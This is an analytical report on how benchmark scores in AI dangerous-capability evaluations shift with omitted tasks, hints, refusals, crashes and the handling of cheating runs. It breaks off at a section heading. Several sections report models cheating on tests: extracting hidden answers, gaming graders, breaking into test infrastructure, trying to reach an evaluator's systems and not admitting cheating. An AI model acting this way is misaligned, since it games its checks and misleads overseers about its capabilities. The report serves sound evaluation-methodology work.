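A score reported only as "17.5% on Cybench" could be Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score or GPT-4o's guided one. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what the model received besides the goal, including whether it had source code or web access. A developer that labels a run "with hints" or "level 1" should also say what the hints contained and whether they came from public sources or from someone who knew the solution. A developer that reports both guided and unguided scores should use the same scoring rule for both, give the number of rounds, answers and attempts allowed in each, and say which score it compared with its threshold.

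OpenAI's account of CVE-Bench in the GPT-5.3-Codex card meets most of these requirements. OpenAI names the prompt, explains the alternative, states that the model had no source code and gives the attempt rule. The card is less clear about Monorepo-Bench, one of two tests OpenAI used to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement. In this test, a model tries to reproduce code changes from a large internal repository. In describing the test, OpenAI says that humans wrote the "prompts, unit tests, and hints" but does not explain what the hints contain or whether every model received them.

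## Leaving tasks out: broken, infeasible and untested tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but 47.2% of the 45 that Anthropic uses as a dangerous-capability test. For each problem, a model gets a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Anthropic's 45 problems are each estimated to take an engineer more than an hour.

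The selection also changes which model looks best, as Anthropic's figures for its recent models show:

| Model | All 500 problems | The 45 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 48.2% |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Chance could explain the small gaps, and Sonnet 4.6's hard-problem score comes from its best-scoring snapshot. Still, Anthropic could truthfully have called either Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6 its best model at software repair.

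### Reasons for leaving a task out

Testers leave tasks out for several reasons, which tend to push the score in different directions.

| Reason | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The task is broken | The tests reject a correct fix | Raises it |
| The task is infeasible | The bug report omits something the tests require | Raises it |
| The tester did not run it | The software would not start on the tester's machines | Either |
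| The model may have seen it in training | The model can recite the official fix | Lowers it |
| It falls outside a chosen difficulty band | The repair takes less than an hour | Lowers it if easy tasks go, raises it if hard ones go |

Broken and infeasible tasks are hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram feature read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails if its function is named differently. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the report describes one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fix the described bug and fail on the other two. One could call either problem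 broken, because the grader rejects a correct answer, or infeasible, because the model lacks information it needs.

"Could not run" is also ambiguous, because a task that is broken at one company may work at another. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version.

### How far missing tasks can move a score

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and a tester reports a score *s* on *m* of them. The model earned *s*·*m* points on those tasks. Each omitted task would have added between 0 and 1 point, so the score *S* on the full set satisfies

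$$\frac{s\,m}{N}\;\le\; S\;\le\;\frac{s\,m+N-m}{N}$$

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4.1, reports results on 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. On a subset of that size, a score of 0.89 implies a full-set score between 78% and 90%, depending on how many of the omitted tasks the model would solve. The range is always as wide as the share of tasks left out, here 12.5 percentage points. The full-set score could be further below a high reported score than above it, and the reverse is true for a low score.

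A rule-out should use the upper limit. A model that scores 45% on 35 of 40 tasks could have scored as much as 52% on all 40, so the result doesn't establish that it is below a 50% threshold. The limits apply to pass@1, pass@k and partial credit, which score each task between 0 and 1, but not to speedups, which have no maximum.

The limits show how much an omission could matter, but not whether it was a mistake. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to filter out faulty ones, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores 80% on the 500 could score anywhere from 24% to 94% on all 1,699. Few people would want the score on all 1,699, because so many of those problems were faulty.

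The reverse calculation starts from a known score on the full set and asks what score a subset could have. If a tester removes *r* of *N* tasks, the model loses between 0 and *r* points, so

$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{SN-r}{N-r}\right)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{SN}{N-r}\right)$$

A model that scores 60% on 50 tasks has 30 points. If a tester removes five tasks, it has between 25 and 30 points out of 45, or 56% to 67%. If a developer reports 70% on the smaller set, something else must also have changed, such as the runs, the scoring rule or the model version. When a tester removes most of the tasks, the possible range is too wide for this check to be useful. For example, Opus 4.6's 80.8% on all 500 SWE-bench problems would be compatible with any score from 0% to 100% on a subset of 45.

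Removing a task raises a model's average if the model scored below its average on that task, and lowers it if the model scored above. Suppose two models average 47% and 20%, and each solves a particular task 30% of the time. Removing that task would raise the first model's average and lower the second's, so an exclusion can favour the stronger model without anyone intending it.

### Three problems from a threshold

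Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 hard problems, just short of Anthropic's threshold of half, or 22.5. If Anthropic removed three problems that the model never solved, the score would be 21.24 out of 42, or 50.6%, which is above the threshold. Removing two would leave the score just below it, at 49.4%.

Opus 4.6 could cross the bar even if it sometimes solved the three removed problems. Each removal lowers the bar by half a point and subtracts whatever the model had earned on that problem from its score. Removing three problems lowers the bar to 21, so the model would cross if it had earned less than 0.24 points on the three together. Removing five lowers the bar to 20, and the model would cross if it solved those five less than about a quarter of the time.

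Newer models need fewer removals to cross:

| Model | Average solved | Score | Never-solved problems to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 2 |

The number of "valid tasks" that Anthropic estimated would take more than an hour rose from 42 in its May 2025 card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to 45 in its November card for Opus 4.5, though both cards used the same wording. A difference of three tasks would be just enough to decide the result for Opus 4.6.

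Anthropic's August addendum for Opus 4.1, which falls between those two cards, gives an average of 18.4 problems solved, with no denominator, alongside 16.6 out of 42 for Opus 4. If the new figure is also out of 42, the score rose by 4.3 percentage points, to 43.8%. If it is out of 45, the score rose by only 1.4 points, to 40.9%, and the two models may have been tested on different problem sets.

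The number of runs behind Opus 4.6's score of 21.24 is also uncertain. Ten trials could not have produced that average, but 25 trials with 531 successes in total would. Anthropic averaged its general SWE-bench results for Sonnet 4.6 over 25 trials, so it may have done something similar for Opus 4.6 on the hard problems. With 25 trials, the standard error from luck would be at most about 0.7 problems, which is less than the effect of three bad problems.

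### Whether any of the 45 are broken

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49, the tests required particular details of the code. In 26, they checked for features that the description did not mention, and the other seven had other faults.

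OpenAI discusses a few of these problems but does not list all 138, so it is unknown how many are among Anthropic's 45. If the 45 were a random draw from the benchmark, about seven would be among the 82 flawed problems, and the chance of at least three would be about 99%. But the 45 are not a random draw. Long repairs are probably more common among the problems that o3 failed, which would raise the number. Anthropic calls its 45 problems "valid", which would lower the number if it means that somebody checked them for faults. The description of the test does not define the word, which might refer only to the review that OpenAI organised in 2024.

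Crossing the threshold would have had limited consequences. The 45 problems test whether a model has reached a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks, and Anthropic had already met its own requirements for a model at that level. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge that the model fell short of the higher threshold, for automated AI research.

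The 45 problems can include a repair that takes 70 minutes, although the checkpoint concerns work of at least two hours. This makes the test easier than the checkpoint requires, so a low score is stronger evidence that a model hasn't reached it, although broken problems weaken that evidence.

### Deciding after the results are in

A tester who decides which tasks to leave out after seeing the results can bias the score, even if each decision looks reasonable. Suppose a test has 40 sound tasks, and a model always solves 20 of them and has a 10% chance per attempt on each of the other 20. Its true pass@1 is 55%. If the tester makes ten attempts at each task, the model will fail every attempt on about seven of the hard ones. Dropping those seven as infeasible leaves 22 points on 33 tasks, which raises the score to 67%.

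A task may be feasible even if no model has solved it. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network until Claude Mythos Preview did. In OpenAI's audit, reviewers found no serious flaw in 56 of the 138 problems that o3 often failed. Dropping all 138 would have discarded up to 56 sound problems and left only the 362 that o3 solved consistently.

A success does not prove that a task is feasible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It passed because it used information about Django's history that a programmer working from the description would not have had.

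Better evidence comes from people who try the task with only the information the model gets. Running the official solution through the grader is a useful first check, because if the grader rejects it, the task is broken. But this check misses the fault in the Pylint problem, because the official fix contains the function name that the tests look for. To catch a fault like that, testers have to try several correct solutions that differ from the official one.

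The choice of which tasks to review also affects the score. OpenAI concentrated on problems that o3 failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good answers. Tests that accept bad answers would mostly be among the 362 problems it did not audit. Reviewing only failures and removing the faulty tasks will raise the score, because nobody has looked for the errors whose correction would lower it. The 59.4% also applies only to the audited problems. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share is at least that high.

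The staff survey that Anthropic relied on for Opus 4.6 involved a similar one-sided check. Eleven of the 16 respondents first said the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three said it probably could with such improvements, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. All five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the final count was 0 of 16. The follow-up was sensible, but Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the other eleven, and questioning just the people who said yes could only lower the count.

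### Problems the model may have seen

The `edit_only` case was one sign of a wider problem with SWE-bench Verified, which draws on public code that AI developers also use for training. To measure the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix and tried different ways of getting the other model to reveal it. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a comment from the code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

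Memorised problems raise a score and broken ones lower it, so the two faults can partly offset each other. Anthropic lists GPT-5.2's score on the benchmark as 80.0%, or 400 of its 500 problems. If the 31 nearly impossible problems it solved are among the 82 flawed ones, and it failed the other 51, removing all 82 would leave 369 successes on 418 problems, a score of 88%. If it had solved none of the 82, removing them would have raised its score to 96%. This calculation is rough because the 80% is an average over runs and the 31 may include problems that the model solved just once.

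When a test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, a score inflated by memorised answers is a safer error than one lowered by broken tasks, which gives false reassurance. A model that stays below the threshold despite having seen some of the answers would presumably do worse on new problems. Memorised problems cause more trouble in comparisons between models. A tester who removes them should remove the same ones from every model's score, so that all the scores have the same denominator.

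Suspected leaks can also give testers a reason to discount inconvenient scores. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and an older model scored clearly below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology tests. On one of the other two tests, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the lower limit. During the runs, Anthropic noticed that models could score very highly on some of the tests by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training. It concluded that both new models were still far from being able to speed up this kind of work. The argument is fair, because the tests were supposed to measure analysis of new pathogens. But searching for leaks only gives testers reasons to doubt high scores, and Anthropic might have found reasons to doubt the low ones if it had searched as carefully for faulty graders.

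### Retired tests

Developers also leave out whole tests. The May 2025 card had two tests for the software checkpoint. One was the set of hard SWE-bench problems, on which both new models stayed below the threshold. In the other, the model had to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file, and it crossed the threshold if it succeeded in at least 20% of its attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both crossed it. Anthropic then declared the second test saturated, meaning it could no longer help rule anything out. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 list only the hard SWE-bench problems for the checkpoint.

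It makes sense to retire a test that every new model passes, but doing so changes the count of results from one threshold crossed out of two to none out of one. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.1 "remained below critical thresholds in all non-saturated evals" was close to true by definition, because the duplicate-removal test counted as saturated once its threshold was crossed.

Anthropic handled another retirement better. Until Opus 4.5, it reported three versions of its kernel task, two of which restricted the optimisations the model could use. The software around the model repeatedly prompted it to look for further improvements, which often led it to break the restrictions in ways the grader did not detect. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic explained that the scores had become "spuriously high", named the two versions it was dropping and said why it still trusted the third. Readers who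 disagree with the decision can at least find the old results and use them to challenge it.

### Keeping broken tasks or dropping them

Broken tasks make a threshold higher than it appears. If seven of Anthropic's 45 problems were impossible to solve, a model would have to solve 59% of the other 38 to reach the threshold of 22.5. If 12 were impossible, it would have to solve 68% of the rest. A developer could then rule out a capability that the model has.

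Flawed tasks also make progress seem to stall. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. If the 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. However, according to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, a later OpenAI audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had faults serious enough to misrepresent models' performance. If all of those were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 70%.

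The argument for keeping broken tasks is that developers can't choose which tasks to count if the set is fixed. Scores also stay comparable across models and companies. Tasks that no model can solve lower every score by the same proportion, so they don't affect the ranking. Reviewers can also be wrong about which tasks are broken. In 2024, three experts reviewed each problem and still missed at least 82 flawed ones, and a later team might make the opposite mistake and reject sound problems.

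Whether to keep impossible tasks depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A few can stay in a comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, provided both models faced the same set. The case for keeping them is much weaker when a developer compares one score with a fixed threshold such as 50%, because every impossible task then counts as evidence of safety. Dropping tasks privately is worse than keeping them or dropping them openly, because readers can't compare the scores or check that the missing tasks were really broken.

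Weighting tasks unequally raises the same difficulty, because leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. In Anthropic's second set of AI research tests, the weights depend on each task's quality and how well it covers important research skills. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the higher research threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, and it would have fallen below 0.6 if about 1.3% of the total weight had moved from a task it solved perfectly to one it failed completely. For Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604, moving less than 0.5% would have been enough. Anthropic reported both scores as above 0.6, so the weights did not help it rule out the threshold, but readers would need to see the weights to know how much the result depends on them.

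### Publishing the list and both scores

The developer can solve most of this by publishing which tasks it left out, why it left out each one, and whether it decided before or after seeing the results. It should give the score both with and without those tasks. If it claims to rule out a dangerous capability, it should also give the score with the omitted tasks counted as solved, since that is the least reassuring result possible.

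Suppose that three of Anthropic's 45 problems turned out to be broken and that Opus 4.6 had never solved them:

| Treatment of the three problems | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep them as failures | 47.2% |
| Leave them out | 50.6% |
| Count them as solved | 53.9% |

The first score is below the threshold and the other two are above it, so the test would not support ruling out the capability. If all three scores had been below 50%, the dispute over the broken problems would not have mattered.

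A developer that discovers a fault only after testing can still limit the bias by checking for the same fault in tasks the model solved and recalculating earlier models' scores on the corrected set. Private tests are harder to publish, because published tasks can end up in training data and some biology tasks could be dangerous to release. A developer could still publish how many tasks it excluded and why, and let an outside evaluator see the results for each task.

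None of those obstacles applies to SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are already public and have their own identifiers. If Anthropic published its list of 45 and OpenAI its list of 82, anyone could easily count how many problems appear on both.

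## Which runs count: cheating, refusals and technical failures

Even when a task is sound and belongs in the test, testers can disagree about how to count a single run. The model may copy the answer from a website or exploit a fault in the grader. It may also refuse, run out of time or stop because a server crashed. A tester can count such a run as a failure or a success, or discard it.

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in four runs, succeeds by cheating in three and fails in three.

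| Treatment of the cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Discard | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The three scores always come in this order, and the gap between the lowest and the highest equals the share of runs in which the model succeeded by cheating. If a score below 50% ruled out the capability, only the score from the first treatment would be low enough.

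Each treatment is a guess about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the three runs as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded at the same rate as in the other seven, but a model may take shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, in which case 57% is too high. A tester can avoid guessing by closing the loophole and running the task again, as Anthropic did with the leaked BrowseComp answers.

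### What testers call cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* sorts what it found into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was meant to require. NIST's *Background* to the study defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

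CAISI found that cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs and 4.8% of the runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench. At those rates, changing how these successes are scored would move a Cybench score by less than half a percentage point and a CVE-Bench score by up to about five points.

AISI reports much higher rates, but it counts all attempts to cheat, including those that fail. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. A model can try a shortcut that doesn't work and then solve the task properly. A tester who fails every run that contains an attempt will therefore report a lower score than one who fails only the runs in which the shortcut worked.

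The wording of the rules also decides which runs count as cheating. CAISI had never told models not to look up Cybench flags online. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes new rules that allow the download and fail any run that does the required damage without using the specified flaw. Under the second rule, AutoGPT would have received no credit for exploiting the easier flaws that Zhu and colleagues' grader accepted.

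### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

The treatment of cheating made an enormous difference when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

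$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR published results under all three treatments:

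| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Under the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Either of the other treatments would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

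The effect is so large because few of METR's tasks are long, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. An invented example shows how this works. A model solves 90% of one-hour tasks honestly. In 20 runs at 16-hour tasks, it has nine honest successes, six cheating runs and five failures. The curve has to pass through the success rates at one hour and at 16 hours:

| Treatment of the six cheating runs | Success at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
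|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% | 13 hours |
| Discard | 64% | 44 hours |
| Count as successes | 75% | 256 hours |

Six runs change the horizon by a factor of 20. Once the model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% at a task length beyond the data, and a small change in its slope moves that point a long way. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

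METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The effect may have been smaller for GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, gives that model's horizon as 5.7 hours under METR's standard method and 13 hours with the exploits counted.

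METR also has to choose which human runs to count. It usually sets a task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it, leaving out those who tried and failed. When a forum user, ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to between 14 and 17, which is small compared with the effect of the cheating runs.

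### Anthropic's kernel task

The question of whether to count runs that break the rules also arises with the two restricted versions of the kernel task that Anthropic dropped from the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic wrote that the inflated scores on these versions measured a mixture of real performance and "willingness to violate instructions".

If Anthropic had kept the two versions and marked the rule-breaking runs as failures, those failures would partly have reflected its own software, which had often prompted the model to break the rules. The version Anthropic kept has no such restrictions, so the same optimisations are legitimate there and there are no such violations for the grader to miss.

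### Refusals

A model that refuses to attack a system recovers no flag, so the refusal counts as a failure unless the tester intervenes. After seeing refusals in early experiments on Cybench, Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge to assess vulnerabilities. After that, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused on ethical grounds.

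Suppose a model refuses 40% of its runs and succeeds in half of the rest. Its pass@1 is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are discarded. The 30% describes what a user would get from the model as released, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill, because an attacker may find a wording that the model accepts. The 50% could also misstate the model's skill if the model refuses the most dangerous tasks and those are harder or easier than the others.

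Repeated attempts remove most of the effect of occasional refusals. If a model refuses half its runs at random and succeeds in 20% of the others, its pass@30 is 96%, compared with 99.9% if it never refused. But if it refuses a task every time, its pass@30 on that task is zero, whatever its ability.

A better solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Anthropic tested several "helpful-only" snapshots of Opus 4.5, which had no safeguards or harmlessness training. It also monitored its hacking tests for refusals and saw no resulting loss of performance. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably also to avoid refusals.

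### Crashes and limits

If a server fails for reasons unrelated to the model, the run provides no information about the model's ability, and the tester should repeat it. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. Zhang and colleagues found that o1-preview often returned an empty response when they limited its output to 2,000 tokens, so they raised the limit to 32,768. With the lower limit, they would have recorded many failures that provided little information about the model's hacking ability.

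Discarding crashed runs can bias a score if crashes are more common in some kinds of run than others. Long runs have more time to crash, for instance, and a model may cause a crash by filling the machine's memory. Repeating runs can also inflate a score if the tester looks for technical faults only among the failures. If a model succeeds in 40% of runs, and the tester mistakes a quarter of its genuine failures for technical ones and repeats each of them once, the score rises to 46% on average.

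Timeouts are different, because real attackers have limits too. It is fair to count a timeout as a failure if the limit matches the one a real attacker would face, but if the tester chose the limit to save money, the run shows only that the model needed more time.

### Whether cheating shows capability

The main reason to count cheating as failure is that a model that copies a flag from a walkthrough has not found the weakness in the system, and a real target usually has no walkthrough. Counting cheating as success is also unfair because it penalises models that follow the instructions, as NIST points out.

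The unfairness could be large, because models differ widely in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In tests by the company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Rates on tests designed to catch cheating may not carry over to capability tests, but any single rule for scoring runs that involve cheating is likely to change some developers' scores much more than others'.

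However, breaking a test can require the same skill the test is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues recount that OpenAI once gave o1-preview a hacking task that was broken by mistake, and the model completed it through a weakness in the test's infrastructure. AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Scoring such a run as an ordinary failure would discard some of the most worrying evidence from the test.

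How much a shortcut reveals depends on whether it would work outside the test:

| What the model did | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Found the answer online | Little, unless attackers could look up the same thing about real targets |
| Crashed the server instead of using the specified flaw | It can disrupt a service, but perhaps not break into one |
| Broke into the test's own infrastructure | Real hacking skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure |
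| Read hidden answers in an AI research task | Little about its ability to do research |

A model that takes a worthless shortcut might still have been able to solve the task properly, which matters most when a tester wants to rule out a capability. Without the shortcut, the model's success rate in the ten-run example could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. The tester should therefore use 70% to rule out the capability and 40% to claim that the model has it. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the tester needs to close the loophole and run the task again.

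CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. This works well for comparing models. But marking common cheating as failure is risky when the goal is to rule out a dangerous capability, because the more often a model cheats, the less capable it appears. Counting cheating as success could let a weak model score 100% by finding an answer file, but a test with that flaw cannot rule out a capability anyway until someone fixes it.

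These treatments apply only to the runs that reviewers catch. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. If reviewers miss one of the three cheating runs in the example, the score under the failure rule rises from 40% to 50%. For a rule-out, missing a cheating run is less dangerous than labeling a legitimate success as cheating, which makes the model look weaker than it is. CAISI's automated reviewers mislabeled successes this way on capture-the-flag tasks, but became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

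## Cybench scores in different reports

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic and xAI both published Cybench scores for new models. Anthropic reported a score of 100% for Claude Mythos Preview, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 53% for Grok 4.20. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 tasks and made ten attempts at each. xAI does not say how many tasks or attempts it used, so readers cannot tell how much of the 47-point gap comes from differences in testing rather than in the models.

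At least four organisations have published Cybench scores, which makes it a good test to follow across reports. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains the 39% score that websites quote for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Princeton University's leaderboard listed nine models as of July 2025. The table lists these scores alongside those from Anthropic's cards and the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Report | Tasks run | Attempts per task | Scoring rule | Guidance | Scores |
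|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 40 | 1 | pass@1 | Unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.5%, o1-preview 10% |
| Princeton, July 2025 | 40 | 1 or 2 | Accuracy | Not stated | o3-mini 25%, o1-preview 20%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17.5% |
| xAI, November 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Success rate | Unguided | Grok 4 43%, Grok 4.1 Thinking 39% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 (Opus 4.5 card) | 39 | 30 | pass@1 | Not stated | Opus 4.5 82%, Sonnet 4.5 60% |
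| Anthropic, February 2026 (Opus 4.6 card) | 37 | 30 | pass@1 | Not stated | Opus 4.6 93%, Opus 4.5 79%, Sonnet 4.5 60% |
| Same card | 37 | 30 | pass@30 | Not stated | Opus 4.6 100% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (Sonnet 4.6 card) | 37 | 30 | pass@1 | Not stated | Sonnet 4.6 90% |
| Same card | 37 | 30 | pass@30 | Not stated | Sonnet 4.6 100% |
| xAI, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Success rate | Unguided | Grok 4.20 53% |
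| Anthropic, April 2026 (Mythos Preview card) | 35 | 10 for Mythos Preview, 30 for the others | pass@1 | Not stated | Mythos Preview 100%, Opus 4.6 100%, Sonnet 4.6 96%, Opus 4.5 89% |

The 30 attempts in the Opus 4.5 card come from a general statement about Anthropic's hacking tests, not from the description of Cybench. The Mythos Preview card shows the scores of the three older models only in a chart, and the figures here come from a summary on the hugobowne GitHub site that transcribes the chart.

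xAI's 39% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 40, since 15 tasks would be 37.5% and 16 would be 40%. The company must therefore have averaged several attempts, left tasks out, or both. Two attempts at each of the 40 tasks with 31 successes would give 39%, for example. xAI does say that it removed the model's safeguards before testing, so refusals should not have lowered the score much.

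### Anthropic's changing subset

Anthropic ran 35 Cybench tasks for Opus 4.1 in August 2025, 39 for Opus 4.5 in November, 37 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 35 for Mythos Preview in April. It cited infrastructure problems as a reason for omitting tasks for the last three models, and also a lack of time for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It did not name the omitted tasks.

Opus 4.5 appears in three of these cards with three different scores: 82%, 79% and 89%. The number of tasks changed each time, so missing tasks are the obvious suspect. The subset check from the section on leaving tasks out can test that explanation. Suppose the 35 tasks used in April all lie within the 37 used in February. Dropping two tasks raises a score most when the model never solved either of them, which gives these upper limits, after allowing for rounding:

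| Model | Score on 37 tasks | Highest possible after dropping two | Reported on 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 exceeds its limit by five percentage points and Opus 4.6 by one. Sonnet 4.6 fails the check by a single run, which is too little to mean anything on its own. It would pass if it had never solved the two missing tasks, but its pass@30 of 100% in February means that it solved every task at least once. With 30 attempts per task, a score that rounds to 90% means at most 1,004 successes in 1,110 attempts. At least two of those successes were on the missing tasks, which leaves at most 1,002 in the other 1,050 attempts, or 95% after rounding.

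The same counting gives a firmer result for Opus 4.6. It failed at least 73 of its 1,110 attempts in February, and at most 58 of those failures were on the two missing tasks. The other 35 tasks therefore had at least 15 failures in February, but an April score that rounds to 100% allows at most five. Since Opus 4.6 had at least ten fewer failures on the same 35 tasks, something other than the task list was different in April.

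Anthropic explains in its chart's caption that its grading software had marked some successful submissions as incorrect, so the new scores may not match the old ones. All three scores rose, which fits this explanation because correcting such errors can only raise a score. For Opus 4.5, the correction would have to change the grades of at least 48 of 1,050 attempts.

Anthropic does not say how many errors it found, which tasks they affected, or whether it regraded the old attempts or ran the older models again. If it reran them, different settings may also have contributed to the change in scores. The April tests ran without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, although the model could record its reasoning with a separate tool. In November, Anthropic tested its best snapshots of Opus 4.5 both with and without extended thinking, and did not say which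 mode produced the 82%.

The grading errors had made the models look less capable than they were. When Anthropic concluded in November that Opus 4.5 did not have catastrophically risky hacking skills, its Cybench score was probably several points too low. This did not affect the conclusion, because Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking and used Cybench only for general coverage. A developer with a threshold of 85% would have ruled the capability out in November and reversed that decision about the same model in April.

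### A fall that the correction does not explain

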